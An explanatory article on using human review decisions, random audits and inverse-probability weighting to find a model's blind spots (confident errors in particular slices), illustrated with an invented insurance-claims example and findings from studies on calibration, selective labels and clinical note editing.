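# Finding a model's blind spots from human review decisions and retraining on them

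## What a blind spot is and why an average error rate hides it

A blind spot is a kind of case that a machine-learning model gets wrong much more often than its overall error rate or its own confidence suggests. Many organizations let a model make the first decision on a document, an image or a request, and have people check some of the results. Each check leaves a record, and enough of these records can show where the model is systematically wrong. The people who retrain the model can then add data for those cases instead of adding more data of every kind.

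A slice is a subset of cases that share a describable property, such as handwritten forms. A review decision is a person's choice to accept, edit, reject or escalate one of the model's outputs. An override is a review decision that changes or rejects the output. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its output being right. A blind spot is a slice, not a single mistake, so finding one requires comparing the error rate inside the slice with the rate one had reason to expect there.

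*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports two geography errors by GPT-5. The model answered that Montreal is further north than London, and that the direction of travel from Ulaanbaatar to Paris is south. Both answers are wrong, and both would fit a model that treats colder cities as more northern. Two answers don't establish that pattern, but a reviewer who corrected only one of them would have had no reason to suspect it.

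### An invented example: sorting insurance claims

An insurance company uses a model to read 20,000 claims a month and sort each one into a category, which determines how the company handles the claim. The company and its figures are fictitious.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Error rate | Errors | Share of all errors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17,000 | 2% | 340 | 42.5% | high |
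| Handwritten | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 20% | low |
| New policy type | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 37.5% | high |
| All | 20,000 | 4% | 800 | 100% | |

The new policy type accounts for 5% of the claims but 37.5% of the errors. It is the blind spot because the model is wrong on 30% of these claims while its confidence is high. The model also gets handwritten claims wrong at twice the average rate, which may or may not count as "much more often", but its low confidence on those claims signals that they may be wrong.

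The team that runs the model doesn't know any of these rates. It has to infer them from the claims, the model's outputs, the confidence attached to each output and its reviewers' decisions.

### Errors with a warning and errors without one

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses "known unknowns" for cases a model gets wrong with low confidence and "unknown unknowns" for cases it gets wrong with high confidence. The paper gives the example of an image classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Color separates the two animals perfectly in the training set, so the classifier can learn to rely on color and ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The confidence score doesn't reveal the error because the same learned rule produces both the score and the label.

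A common arrangement sends people only the cases where the model has low confidence. Suppose the claims reviewers have time for 2,000 claims a month and take the least confident ones, which are the handwritten claims. If they catch every error there, they find 160, about twice as many as they would find in 2,000 randomly chosen claims. But 640 errors remain, 300 of them in the new policy type. The same kinds of errors will be missed next month, because reviewers never open the claims that contain them. Retraining on the resulting overrides will teach the model about handwriting but nothing about the new policies.

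Low confidence is still a useful guide to errors. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests a way of estimating confidence with current language models. Setting aside the least confident tenth of episodes raised accuracy on the rest in all thirty-six test settings, by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The least confident fifth contained half of all errors, compared with 45% when the models put their confidence into words. The other half lay among episodes that a reviewer who starts with the least confident would reach last or never. A ranking by confidence cannot show whether those errors are spread evenly or concentrated in particular slices of the data. Errors can also occur where the model is very confident. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), simple programmed checks on a model's output, such as a check for objects that flicker in and out of a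 video, caught errors at around the 94th percentile of the model's confidence.

Not every confident error points to a blind spot. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that earlier work counted any error above a fixed confidence level, typically 65%, as an unknown unknown. A model that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so a search for such errors may find only those the confidence already implies. For example, the 17,000 ordinary claims contain 340 errors, more than the new policy type does. Most of these presumably come with high confidence, but they amount to an error rate of only 2%. Maurer and Bennette propose searching instead for places where errors exceed the rate that the confidence implies, which is the excess that the definition of a blind spot is meant to capture.

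### Treating uncertainty as uniform

A team can measure its model with some care and still overlook the new policy type, if it lets one figure stand in for cases that differ. The plainest such figure is the average error rate. It is a weighted sum of the slice error rates, with each slice's share of the cases as its weight:

0.85 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.017 + 0.008 + 0.015 = 0.04

If the model did as well on the new policy type as on ordinary claims, the average error rate would be 2.6%. An error rate fifteen times as high on a whole line of business therefore raises the average by only 1.4 points, which a team could easily attribute to a bad month. The average can also improve while the model does no better on the new policy type. If errors on ordinary claims were halved, the average would fall to 3.15%, but there would still be 300 errors in the new policy type.

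A single confidence threshold for all cases makes a similar mistake at the level of individual decisions. The model's output stands whenever its confidence clears the threshold, and otherwise the case goes to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of images and text. They split each dataset into groups, raised the threshold step by step and tracked accuracy on the cases that the model still answered. Average accuracy rose on all five. The group with the lowest accuracy at the outset fared differently:

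- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the worst group went from 65% to 75% once the model answered only its more confident half of the cases, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On CelebA, photographs that the model sorts by hair color, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The more confident the model was on those photographs, the more likely it was to be wrong.
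- On the other three datasets the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose, usually by little, and sometimes fell.

The explanation is how confident the model is when it gets each group wrong. Raising the threshold removes the least confident answers, both right and wrong, so accuracy improves only if the removed answers have a higher error rate than the ones that remain. Jones and colleagues found that in the worst groups, the model made disproportionately many errors with high confidence, and a threshold does not remove those. In one of their datasets, a model checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

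Earlier work had already found misleading correlations of this kind in the five datasets, so they show what can happen but not how often. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) likewise distinguishes settings where withholding low-confidence decisions helps steadily from those where it can do harm.

Rare cases, though, tend to get low confidence scores, which would send them to a reviewer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that small groups supply few training examples, which lowers confidence, so a threshold withholds answers most often from the smallest groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also links uncertainty to under-represented groups and warns that handing those cases to people can widen existing gaps. The handwritten claims fit this pattern well. The white dogs are a counterexample, because the classifier was confident about them even though its training set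 contained none.

Calibration is the standard test of whether confidence deserves belief, and here too the usual check runs over all cases at once. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain it with the weather: on the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. For a model's confidence the condition is that, for every value v,

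P(output is right | confidence = v) = v

This condition is weak. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day meets it, and so would a claims model that gave every claim a confidence of 96%.

A model can do better than that and still hide its errors on the new policy type. Suppose it assigns 92% confidence to every handwritten claim and about 96.4% to every other claim. It gets 92% of the handwritten claims right and, with 640 errors, about 96.4% of the other 18,000. The calibration is perfect, so comparing confidence with outcomes over the whole month would reveal no problem. Yet the confidence implies about 36 errors on the new policy type, and 300 occur. On ordinary claims it implies about 604, and 340 occur. The confidence is somewhat too low on the 17,000 ordinary claims and far too high on the 1,000 claims of the new type, and the two differences cancel.

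Gopalan and Hu give the medical version: a model that predicts disease risk, calibrated over the general population and miscalibrated for a small group of patients with a certain history. The remedy is to ask for calibration within slices as well,

P(output is right | confidence = v, case is in slice s) = v

for every slice in some large collection. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced this stronger condition under the name multicalibration, on the ground that the guarantees of ordinary calibration are too coarse.

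The gap between the two conditions appears in practice. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, compared several correction methods on eleven public datasets. Isotonic regression, a standard adjustment of a model's scores, did best on overall calibration, but it reduced the worst miscalibration among subgroups by only 9.6% on average and made it worse on three datasets. MCGrad, which searches the data for regions where scores and outcomes disagree and corrects them over repeated rounds, reduced that worst-subgroup miscalibration by 56.1%. Meta, where most of the team works, uses the method on hundreds of models. In 27 live comparisons with Platt scaling, another overall adjustment, MCGrad did significantly better in 24. Meta is reporting on its own method, so the results call for some caution, but the difference on public data is large.

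Even so, checking calibration by slice requires known outcomes for every kind of case. The claims team knows outcomes only for the cases reviewers have looked at, and because only low-confidence cases are sent to them, reviewers haven't seen any claims of the new policy type.

### From "Beat the Machine" to slices

*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost that later became a journal article, starts from this shortage of known outcomes. Its example is a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisements do not appear beside it. When the firm misses a hateful page, usually nobody tells it. Hateful pages are also rare, fewer than one in a thousand. They estimated that if a classifier gets 95% of each class right, someone checking pages at random would have to look at about 20,000 to find one missed page of hate speech, and would also find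 about 1,000 false alarms. Active learning, the practice of paying people to label the cases most useful for training, offered little help because most versions pick the cases the model is least certain about and so, in their words, "look exactly where we don't want to look".

They instead paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to submit pages that the workers expected the classifier to get wrong. Trusted judges checked the submissions. A successful page earned up to 50 cents, in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. The task took several attempts to design. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, because these were easier to find, so the task had to specify which kind of error to look for.

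For comparison, other people inspected pages drawn in equal numbers from each band of confidence, a common procedure that already favors doubtful cases. They found classifier errors on 16% of the pages for an adult-content classifier and 9% for a hate-speech classifier. Among the pages the workers submitted, the error rates were more than 25% and 27%, respectively. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier's confidence was 100%. The error rates measure how productive each search was, not how often the classifiers failed on everyday traffic, because the workers chose pages to make the classifiers fail.

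Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model on only the pages that workers had submitted, and it learned to distinguish the offensive ones from the harmless ones quite well. It could not have done so if the errors were unrelated, so they seem to have formed coherent regions that the original classifiers had missed. The new model did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and a model trained on that sample did poorly on the workers' pages, which shows that the two searches had found different kinds of errors.

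Later work also relied on the idea that confident errors cluster, but differed in who searched for them. Lakkaraju and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which confident cases a person should check. When they grouped cases by similarity, the unknown unknowns were more concentrated than under random grouping, with 32–37% lower entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread across the groups. Some clustering was expected, because the researchers had created the gap in the training data themselves in three of their four datasets. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, returned to crowd workers, showing them rules and asking for cases that contradicted those rules. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the term "blind spot" to agents that learn in simulation, such as a driving system that has never encountered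 an ambulance and confidently drives on when one approaches.

An organization that already employs reviewers can start with their daily decisions. The team records these decisions, selects some of the cases for review at random, and allows for reviewers' mistakes. It groups the errors into slices it can describe, trains a second model to estimate where else errors are likely, and tests each suspected blind spot on fresh cases. The team then looks for the cause of each confirmed blind spot, chooses which to fix first, collects new data for those slices, and retrains the model. Finally, it checks the retrained model on cases that were not used in the search or the retraining.

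## Collecting review decisions: what to record and which cases to review

To find a model's blind spots, a team needs a record of the model's original answer, its confidence and how the case reached a reviewer, as well as the final answer. A review tool built only to finish cases needs to save little more than the final answer. The team has to save the other details at the time, because a few months later it may have replaced the model or changed the rules that pick cases for review.

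### What each record should contain

The table shows an invented record for one claim of the new policy type.

| Field | Example | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The form and its text as the model received them, with the policy type | To group similar errors, and to check whether the input contained the right answer |
| Output | Water damage | To compare with the correction |
| Confidence | 96.4% | To separate errors that came with a warning from errors that did not |
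| Model version | 3.2 | To keep an old model's errors out of the new model's counts |
| Why a person reviewed it | Random draw | To separate chance draws from complaints and low confidence |
| Inclusion probability | 5% | To work out how many claims this one stands for |
| Decision | Edit | To count overrides |
| Corrected output | Flood | To see which categories the model confuses |
| Reason | This policy covers floods separately | To tell an error from a preference or from new information |
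| Reviewer | R7 | To compare people who review similar claims |
| Time spent | 140 seconds | To notice decisions too quick to have involved reading |

The inclusion probability is the chance that this claim would be selected for review. It is the field a team is most likely to leave out, because it isn't needed to settle the claim. But without it, nobody can reliably generalize from the reviewed claims to all 20,000.

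The reviewer's identity matters because people differ so much in how readily they change things. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of physicians who corrected notes that a model had drafted from their conversations with patients, the average share of words changed was 1.9% for one physician and 69.3% for another. Some of that gap reflects the work, since ear, nose and throat specialists changed far more than family doctors. But the three radiologists in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* all did the same kind of task, and they accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of a model's suggestions. If one strict reviewer handles all the claims from one region, that region will look like a blind spot.

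### What each decision shows

An acceptance is the weakest evidence of the four. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes in the pilot study unedited, which could mean that those notes were good or that nobody read them closely. The review article *For the record* adds that omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The time field helps a little. A reviewer who accepts a four-page claim after three seconds has hardly judged it, although a long time may only mean that the reviewer left the claim open while doing something else.

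An edit shows that the reviewer preferred something else, but the reasons vary. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders went through notes from 200 medical visits. Clinicians mostly edited facts, such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%) or symptoms (30.3%), and less often edited terminology (11.6%) or style (7.2%). A count of all edits would therefore mix errors with matters of taste.

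Even a factual edit may not reveal an error that the model could have avoided. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 visits for which a commercial product had drafted part of the clinical note. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one "ungrounded" edit, meaning a change that the model's input does not support. For example, the clinician may have seen a lab result that the model never received. The researchers separately mark personal edits, which reflect one clinician's habits, such as a preference for bullet points.

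The distinction affects what a model learns from the records. Real edits of this kind are not public, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial set from hospital records by having a language model revise drafts toward the summaries clinicians had written. Three small models trained on the revised drafts produced summaries closer to the clinicians' own, but their scores for factual accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 2.32 to 2.14, from 3.39 to 1.94 and from 2.92 to 1.95. The models had learned to add details that were not in their input. When the researchers undid the edits that the input did not support and then trained the models, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

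Sorting the edits was uncertain. A language model did it, and its labels for whether an edit was clinical matched the experts' on about three quarters of edits. Its labels for whether the input supported an edit matched on 78% for one of the three models. Its labels for whether an edit was personal matched only 52% of the time, and the experts were unanimous on just 64% of those edits. Reviewers could supply much of this information directly if their screen had a short list of reasons, including "information not in the file" and "wording only".

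A rejection shows that the reviewer would not use the output, but without a corrected answer, the team learns only that the model was wrong, not what the right answer was. An escalation shows less about the model than about the reviewer, who couldn't decide or wasn't allowed to. The team should treat the correct answer as unknown until someone settles the claim, then add the final answer to the same record. Repeated escalations on one kind of claim are still worth checking, because that kind may be new to everyone.

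Corrections can also be worse training material than answers the same reviewer would have written from scratch, because a reviewer who starts from the model's answer may stop editing once it is good enough.

### Recording decisions during live work

Asking reviewers for all this takes time, and they may fill in forms carelessly when customers are waiting. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb that is relevant to both concerns. Airbnb's customer support system searches a store of policies, guides and past cases, and a language model drafts replies from the results. Human support agents choose what to send. Before the pilot, annotators labeled logged conversations, largely in spreadsheets, and each model update took three months.

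In the pilot, 40 agents serving customers in the United States labeled more than 5,000 cases as they handled them, about 11 a day each. They worked in a messaging channel where customers expect a reply within hours. For each case the agent recorded four things:

- which of two suggested replies was better, and by how much
- whether the agent adopted a suggestion, with the reasons in free text
- whether each document that the model had used was relevant
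- what knowledge was missing, such as a policy the agent relied on and the search had not found

Airbnb says these agents remained about as productive as colleagues who did no labeling. The median time for each of the four steps was one to two minutes, but the means were three to five minutes because some cases took much longer.

Human experts and a language model then checked the labels against what the agent had written to the customer. A label failed if, for example, the agent marked a cancellation policy as irrelevant and then quoted it. Agreement was higher for labels made during live work than for the older offline ones on all three steps that the team could compare: 83.2% versus 63.5% for preferences, 77.5% versus 72.1% for adoption, and 92.3% versus 43.6% for the relevance of documents. The offline tools could not record missing knowledge properly, so there is no comparison for that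 step. The check measures consistency, so an agent who sends a wrong answer and records having adopted it still passes.

A second test, on about 2,000 cases, compared labeling immediately with waiting until the conversation was over. Timing made almost no difference to the first three steps. For missing knowledge, agreement was 63.9% when agents waited and 76.5% when they labeled immediately. These figures average the human and machine checks, and most of the difference came from the machine check, where the score rose by 18.5 points, compared with 6.5 for the human experts. An improvement is still plausible, since an agent who has just searched for a policy remembers which one it was. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing knowledge immediately where response times permit and leaving the rest until after the reply.

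Airbnb then retrained its models on the labels and tested them on more recent cases from the same pilot. Recall is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 75 results, and precision is the share of the top eight results that are relevant.

| Measure | Before retraining | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
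| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation accuracy | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live labels improved recall by 11.7%, precision by 14.8% and helpfulness by 8.4% over the original system, and agents adopted suggestions 4.5% more often. The gains over offline labels are smaller, and they may be somewhat overstated because the test cases also came from the live process.

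Part of the advantage seems to come from filtering. Before training, a language model removed labels that looked inconsistent or unsupported, which made up 14.3% of the examples for the search models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. Without the filter, recall dropped from 0.708 to 0.670 and citation accuracy from 0.131 to 0.112, while the other measures hardly changed. Offline labels gave the same two lower figures. That could be a coincidence, but it suggests that cleaning the records may matter as much as when people make them.

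Agents' preferences alone also didn't ensure accurate citations. Training on the replies that agents clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred replies that agents had also adopted raised both, to 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for citation accuracy.

Finally, retraining on a mixture of old and new labels worked better than retraining on new labels alone. Precision was 8% higher on older cases and, more surprisingly, 4% higher on recent ones. A team that collects data for a newly found blind spot would therefore benefit from keeping its old records.

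The pilot gives no direct evidence that targeted retraining works, because it compared ways of annotating rather than comparing retraining aimed at particular weaknesses with retraining on everything. Its labels also came from whatever cases reached 40 agents in one channel. Zhao and colleagues plan to correct for this selection in future work, but a team that wants error rates from its records needs to make that correction first.

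### Errors appear only where someone looked

Review records contain errors only from the cases that were reviewed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core of the problem as having to judge a new system using data from the decision process that system is meant to improve. Medicine has a similar, older problem called verification bias, which arises when doctors check the diagnosis only in patients whose first test looked worrying.

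*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example. Of 500 people screened for cancer, 100 have an abnormal scan. Seventy-five of them agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if they are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 50 of the 400 people with normal scans have cancer, as do about 67 of the 100 with abnormal scans, so the scan catches only about 57% of cancers.

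A company that reviews low-confidence outputs has the same problem. The model's warning is like the abnormal scan, and the human review is like the biopsy. Its review records will make the warning look much more reliable than it is.

Selection can reverse a pattern as well as hide errors. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients who had all gone on to catheterization, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The models learned to predict which of these patients would then have a procedure to restore blood flow. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among tested patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. For patients whom doctors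 had not tested, the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days as the outcome. There the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which means they tended to rank the patients in more danger lower.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to test. A doctor sends a patient with a normal electrocardiogram for an invasive test only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood result, is alarming. Among tested patients, a normal recording is therefore associated with hidden disease, and a model given only the recording learns to treat a normal one as a sign of danger. The two groups had different outcome measures, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a simulation with known probabilities produced the same failure. Models trained only on forms of the disease that show up on an electrocardiogram still scored between 0.680 and 0.709 among untested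 patients.

Claims reviewers also act on information that the model lacks. Suppose they open any claim after the claimant calls to complain. Ordinary claims reviewed for this reason will contain many more errors than ordinary claims in general, and nobody knows the probability that a given claimant will call. These records are useful for finding examples of errors, but the team should mark their inclusion probability as unknown and leave them out of any estimate of an error rate.

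### Weighting each case by its chance of review

When the team knows the inclusion probabilities, it can undo the selection. Number the cases from 1 to N. Let yᵢ be 1 if a reviewer would override the output on case i and 0 otherwise, let Rᵢ be 1 if the case goes to review, and let πᵢ be the probability of that. The team wants the total number of overrides that would result if reviewers saw everything:

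T = Σ yᵢ

It knows yᵢ only for reviewed cases. The estimate is to count each observed override 1/πᵢ times:

T̂ = Σ Rᵢyᵢ / πᵢ

Over many repetitions of the random draw, Rᵢ averages πᵢ, so the average of the estimate is

E(T̂) = Σ πᵢyᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ = T

The two probabilities cancel, provided none of them is zero. This is inverse-probability weighting, in which a case that had a one-in-twenty chance of being reviewed counts as twenty cases. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* applies the same arithmetic to medical tests. Where doctors verified 109 of 111 patients with a particular pair of results, a count of 8 becomes 8 × 111/109, or about 8.15.

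Suppose the insurance company raises its review capacity from 2,000 to 2,950 claims a month and stops choosing claims by confidence alone. It divides the claims into the three kinds and reviews a random sample of each.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Reviewed | Inclusion probability | Weight | Overrides | Override rate | Weighted overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17,000 | 1,700 | 10% | 10 | 57 | 3.4% | 570 |
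| Handwritten | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 1.67 | 89 | 7.4% | 148 |
| New policy type | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 20 | 11 | 22% | 220 |
| All | 20,000 | 2,950 | | | 157 | | 938 |

The new policy type has the fewest overrides, 11 out of 157. Handwritten claims have the most, 89, because reviewers opened 60% of those claims. A team that retrained on the overrides as they came in would get more than half of its new examples from handwritten claims and 7% from the new policies. But the new policy type has by far the highest override rate, and ordinary claims have the lowest.

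The weighted totals rank the groups differently again. Ordinary claims come first because there are so many of them. Their 570 overrides exceed the 340 real errors because reviewers also override some correct outputs. The new policy type now has 220 overrides and handwriting has 148. The team needs both the rate, to see where the model is weak, and the weighted total, to see how much of the correction work each weakness causes.

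The weights also correct the estimated override rate for all outputs. Without them, the estimate is 5.3% (157 of 2,950), which is too high because handwritten claims are overrepresented among those reviewed. The weighted estimate is 4.7% (938 of 20,000).

Large weights make estimates unstable. Each override on a new-policy claim adds 20 to the total, so if reviewers had found 9 instead of 11, the estimate would be 180 instead of 220. The cancer example has the same weakness. Its source's title states that the corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, meaning cancers that the scan missed. The correction in that example depends on the five people in whom the 40 biopsies found cancer. The estimated sensitivity was 57%, but it would have been 62% if the biopsies had found four cancers and 53% if they had found six.

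### Why some reviews have to be random

Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of review. In the company's first arrangement, reviewers take only the 2,000 least confident claims, so each handwritten claim has an inclusion probability of 1 and every other claim has a probability of 0. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the weighted total is 160 errors when there are really 800, and nothing in the records would look wrong.

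Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for what partial records establish on their own. It assumes first that every unreviewed output is wrong and then that every one is right. For the first arrangement, reviewers have confirmed 1,840 correct outputs and 18,000 remain unseen. The model's accuracy could therefore be anything from

1,840 / 20,000 = 9.2%

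to

(1,840 + 18,000) / 20,000 = 99.2%

No one seriously expects 9.2%, but the reason for doubting it has to come from outside the records.

More elaborate statistics don't remove the difficulty. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the records include every relevant factor, because past decisions can leave some cases with no known outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two conditions for exact estimates. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, selection must not depend on the outcome, and every kind of case must have a real chance of selection. Selecting cases through complaints violates the first condition, and using a strict confidence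 threshold violates the second.

A random audit, which reviews cases drawn by chance regardless of the model's confidence, satisfies both. Suppose the company keeps its queue of 2,000 low-confidence claims and adds an audit of 2% of all claims. About 40 of the 400 audited claims are handwritten and already in the queue, so the audit adds about 360 reviews. On average, these include 340 ordinary claims with about 7 errors and 20 claims of the new policy type with 6. Each reviewed claim represents 50, so the weighted error totals come out near the true figures of 340 and 300. Six errors in 20 claims is thin evidence after one month, but after six months there would be about 36 in 120.

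Where a case can reach reviewers by two independent routes, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, its inclusion probability is

π = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which the tool can calculate when it makes the draw. A claim with a 10% chance of selection for its size and a 2% chance in the audit has a probability of 11.8%. Reviewers must also finish the claims they draw. If they can skip the tedious ones, the real probabilities are no longer the ones on record, and the team has to estimate them.

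An audit can be more likely to select some cases than others, as long as the probability of selecting each case is known. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which uses language models to classify descriptions of grants, grouped the texts by how three models had voted, and people checked a sample from each group. The 71 largest research grants and commitments were certain to be included. An insurer might do the same with its most expensive claims. Another 391 texts had no chance of being selected, which is harmless only if they add nothing to the total.

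*Governance by Evidence* (2025) concerns a different kind of text, research publications, but its audit adds a useful precaution. The person checking a sample of 1,000 out of 19,405 records did not see the model's labels, so they could not accept them out of habit. This takes more effort than ordinary review because the reviewer has to work out each answer from the start, so a company might reserve it for the audit.

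### How to divide the reviews

The best way to divide checks among groups depends on what the team wants to know. Choi and colleagues tested this for estimating overall accuracy, using 8,000 multiple-choice questions whose answers they already knew. They grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence, checked a random sample from each group and weighted the results by group size. The method requires random draws within each group, but the stated confidence need not be accurate. With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5, checking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because it put too many checks on confidence levels the model rarely used. Checking in proportion to group size gave an error of 2.46 points, close to the 2.41 from the best possible division.

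By that standard, the insurance company should have reviewed about 148 claims of the new policy type instead of 50. Proportional shares suit an overall average, but a team looking for blind spots also wants a usable rate for each small group. It can review more than a proportional share of cases from small groups if it still weights each group by its true size when calculating the overall figure. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also specifies this weighting.

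Another way to save reviews is to pick likely errors more often. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the cases into groups and, within each group, raise a case's chance of selection according to a score such as the model's uncertainty. They then weight the results to correct for the uneven selection. On a set of handwritten digits where the model was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about one ninth of the mean squared error of 100 labels drawn at random. The gains were smaller on other datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, using the score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but using it with the groups did better. On two other datasets, the score alone did best.

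Marsigli and Lopez de Haro warn that the gains shrink when the score poorly matches the actual errors. This is the case in a blind spot. If selection follows uncertainty, confident errors get the smallest chances of review and the largest weights. Most samples will miss them, and the occasional sample that catches some will produce a very high total. Setting a minimum review probability for every case limits this problem. With a minimum of 2%, no case can have a weight above 50.

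### Searching for confident errors

Random sampling measures error rates fairly but is a slow way to collect examples of a rare error. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their method to find as many confident errors as possible with a fixed number of checks. It covers one category at a time, such as the images that a model labels "cat", and only outputs with confidence above 65%. It does not need access to the model's workings or training data.

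The first step divides these outputs into groups. An algorithm lists simple descriptions that many cases share, each a combination of conditions on recorded features. It then selects descriptions one at a time until every case is in a group. It favors short descriptions that cover many ungrouped cases, and groups whose cases have similar features and confidence and differ from the cases in other groups.

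The second step decides which group to sample next. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each group is a machine, and a confident error is a payout, less a small charge for the reviewer's effort. The algorithm begins with one case from each group. After that it always chooses the group with the highest value of

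average payout so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of checks and nᵢ the number in group i. The second term is a bonus for groups that the algorithm has barely tried. Suppose there have been 100 checks, and ignore the charge for effort. A group with 8 errors in 40 checks scores 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68. A group with no errors in 4 checks scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the next case comes from there. If it keeps yielding nothing, its bonus shrinks and the algorithm returns to the first group.

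Lakkaraju and colleagues adjusted the standard formula because a checked case does not go back into its group, so the share of errors among the remaining cases changes with every draw. Their version gives earlier results less weight as the group gets smaller, and it weights the counts the same way in both terms of the formula.

They tested the method by letting it select one fifth of the confident cases in each dataset for review. On photographs of cats and dogs, the algorithm kept selecting from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the training set lacked. It soon stopped selecting white cats, which the model could already recognize. It came closer to the best possible sequence of choices than random checking did, and also did better than checking the least confident of the eligible cases or those least like the training data. Among bandit formulas, theirs was best on three of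 the four datasets, and a standard one did slightly better on the fourth.

This assumes that the errors cluster and that the recorded features can describe the clusters. If the insurance company's records did not include the policy type or anything that varies with it, no grouping could isolate the new policies, and the search would do no better than chance. This is a good reason to save more about each input than the model uses. The review budget is large. Every claim in the example is above 65% confidence, so reviewing a fifth of them would mean 4,000 reviews a month. The experiments also used known answers in place of reviewers, who make mistakes.

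Maurer and Bennette reran the comparison on the same four sources of data, with a different measure of success. They divided the number of errors found by the number that the model's confidence implied:

errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

A ratio of 1 means that the search found only as many errors as the model's confidence predicted. On two sets of sentences from film reviews and summaries, all the methods did about equally well. On the cat and dog photographs, the bandit's typical ratio was no higher than that from simply checking the least confident eligible cases. Maurer and Bennette's own method, which rewards very confident errors that lie far apart, had a ratio 1.6 times as high. So the bandit's advantage in finding many errors did not extend to finding places where the model is overconfident.

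Their ratio can be applied to the insurance company's reviews by counting overrides as errors. At the confidence levels assumed earlier, 92% for handwritten claims and about 96.4% for the rest, the 1,700 ordinary claims should contain about 60 errors, the 1,200 handwritten claims 96, and the 50 new-policy claims fewer than 2. Reviewers overrode 57, 89 and 11, respectively. The ratios of overrides to expected errors are 0.9, 0.9 and 6.2, so only the new policy type stands out.

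This kind of search can't replace the audit, because its choices depend on what it has already found. If a group happens to show no errors in its first few draws, the search draws from it less often afterwards, which can leave the group's estimated error rate permanently too low. The simplest solution is to run both in parallel and mark each record as coming from the search or the audit. The team can then use the search to find examples of errors and the audit to calculate error rates.

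## Separating the model's errors from the reviewers' errors

Reviewers overrode some correct outputs, which pushed the weighted total for ordinary claims above the number of real errors. Reviewers also accept some wrong outputs, so a count of overrides can be too high or too low.

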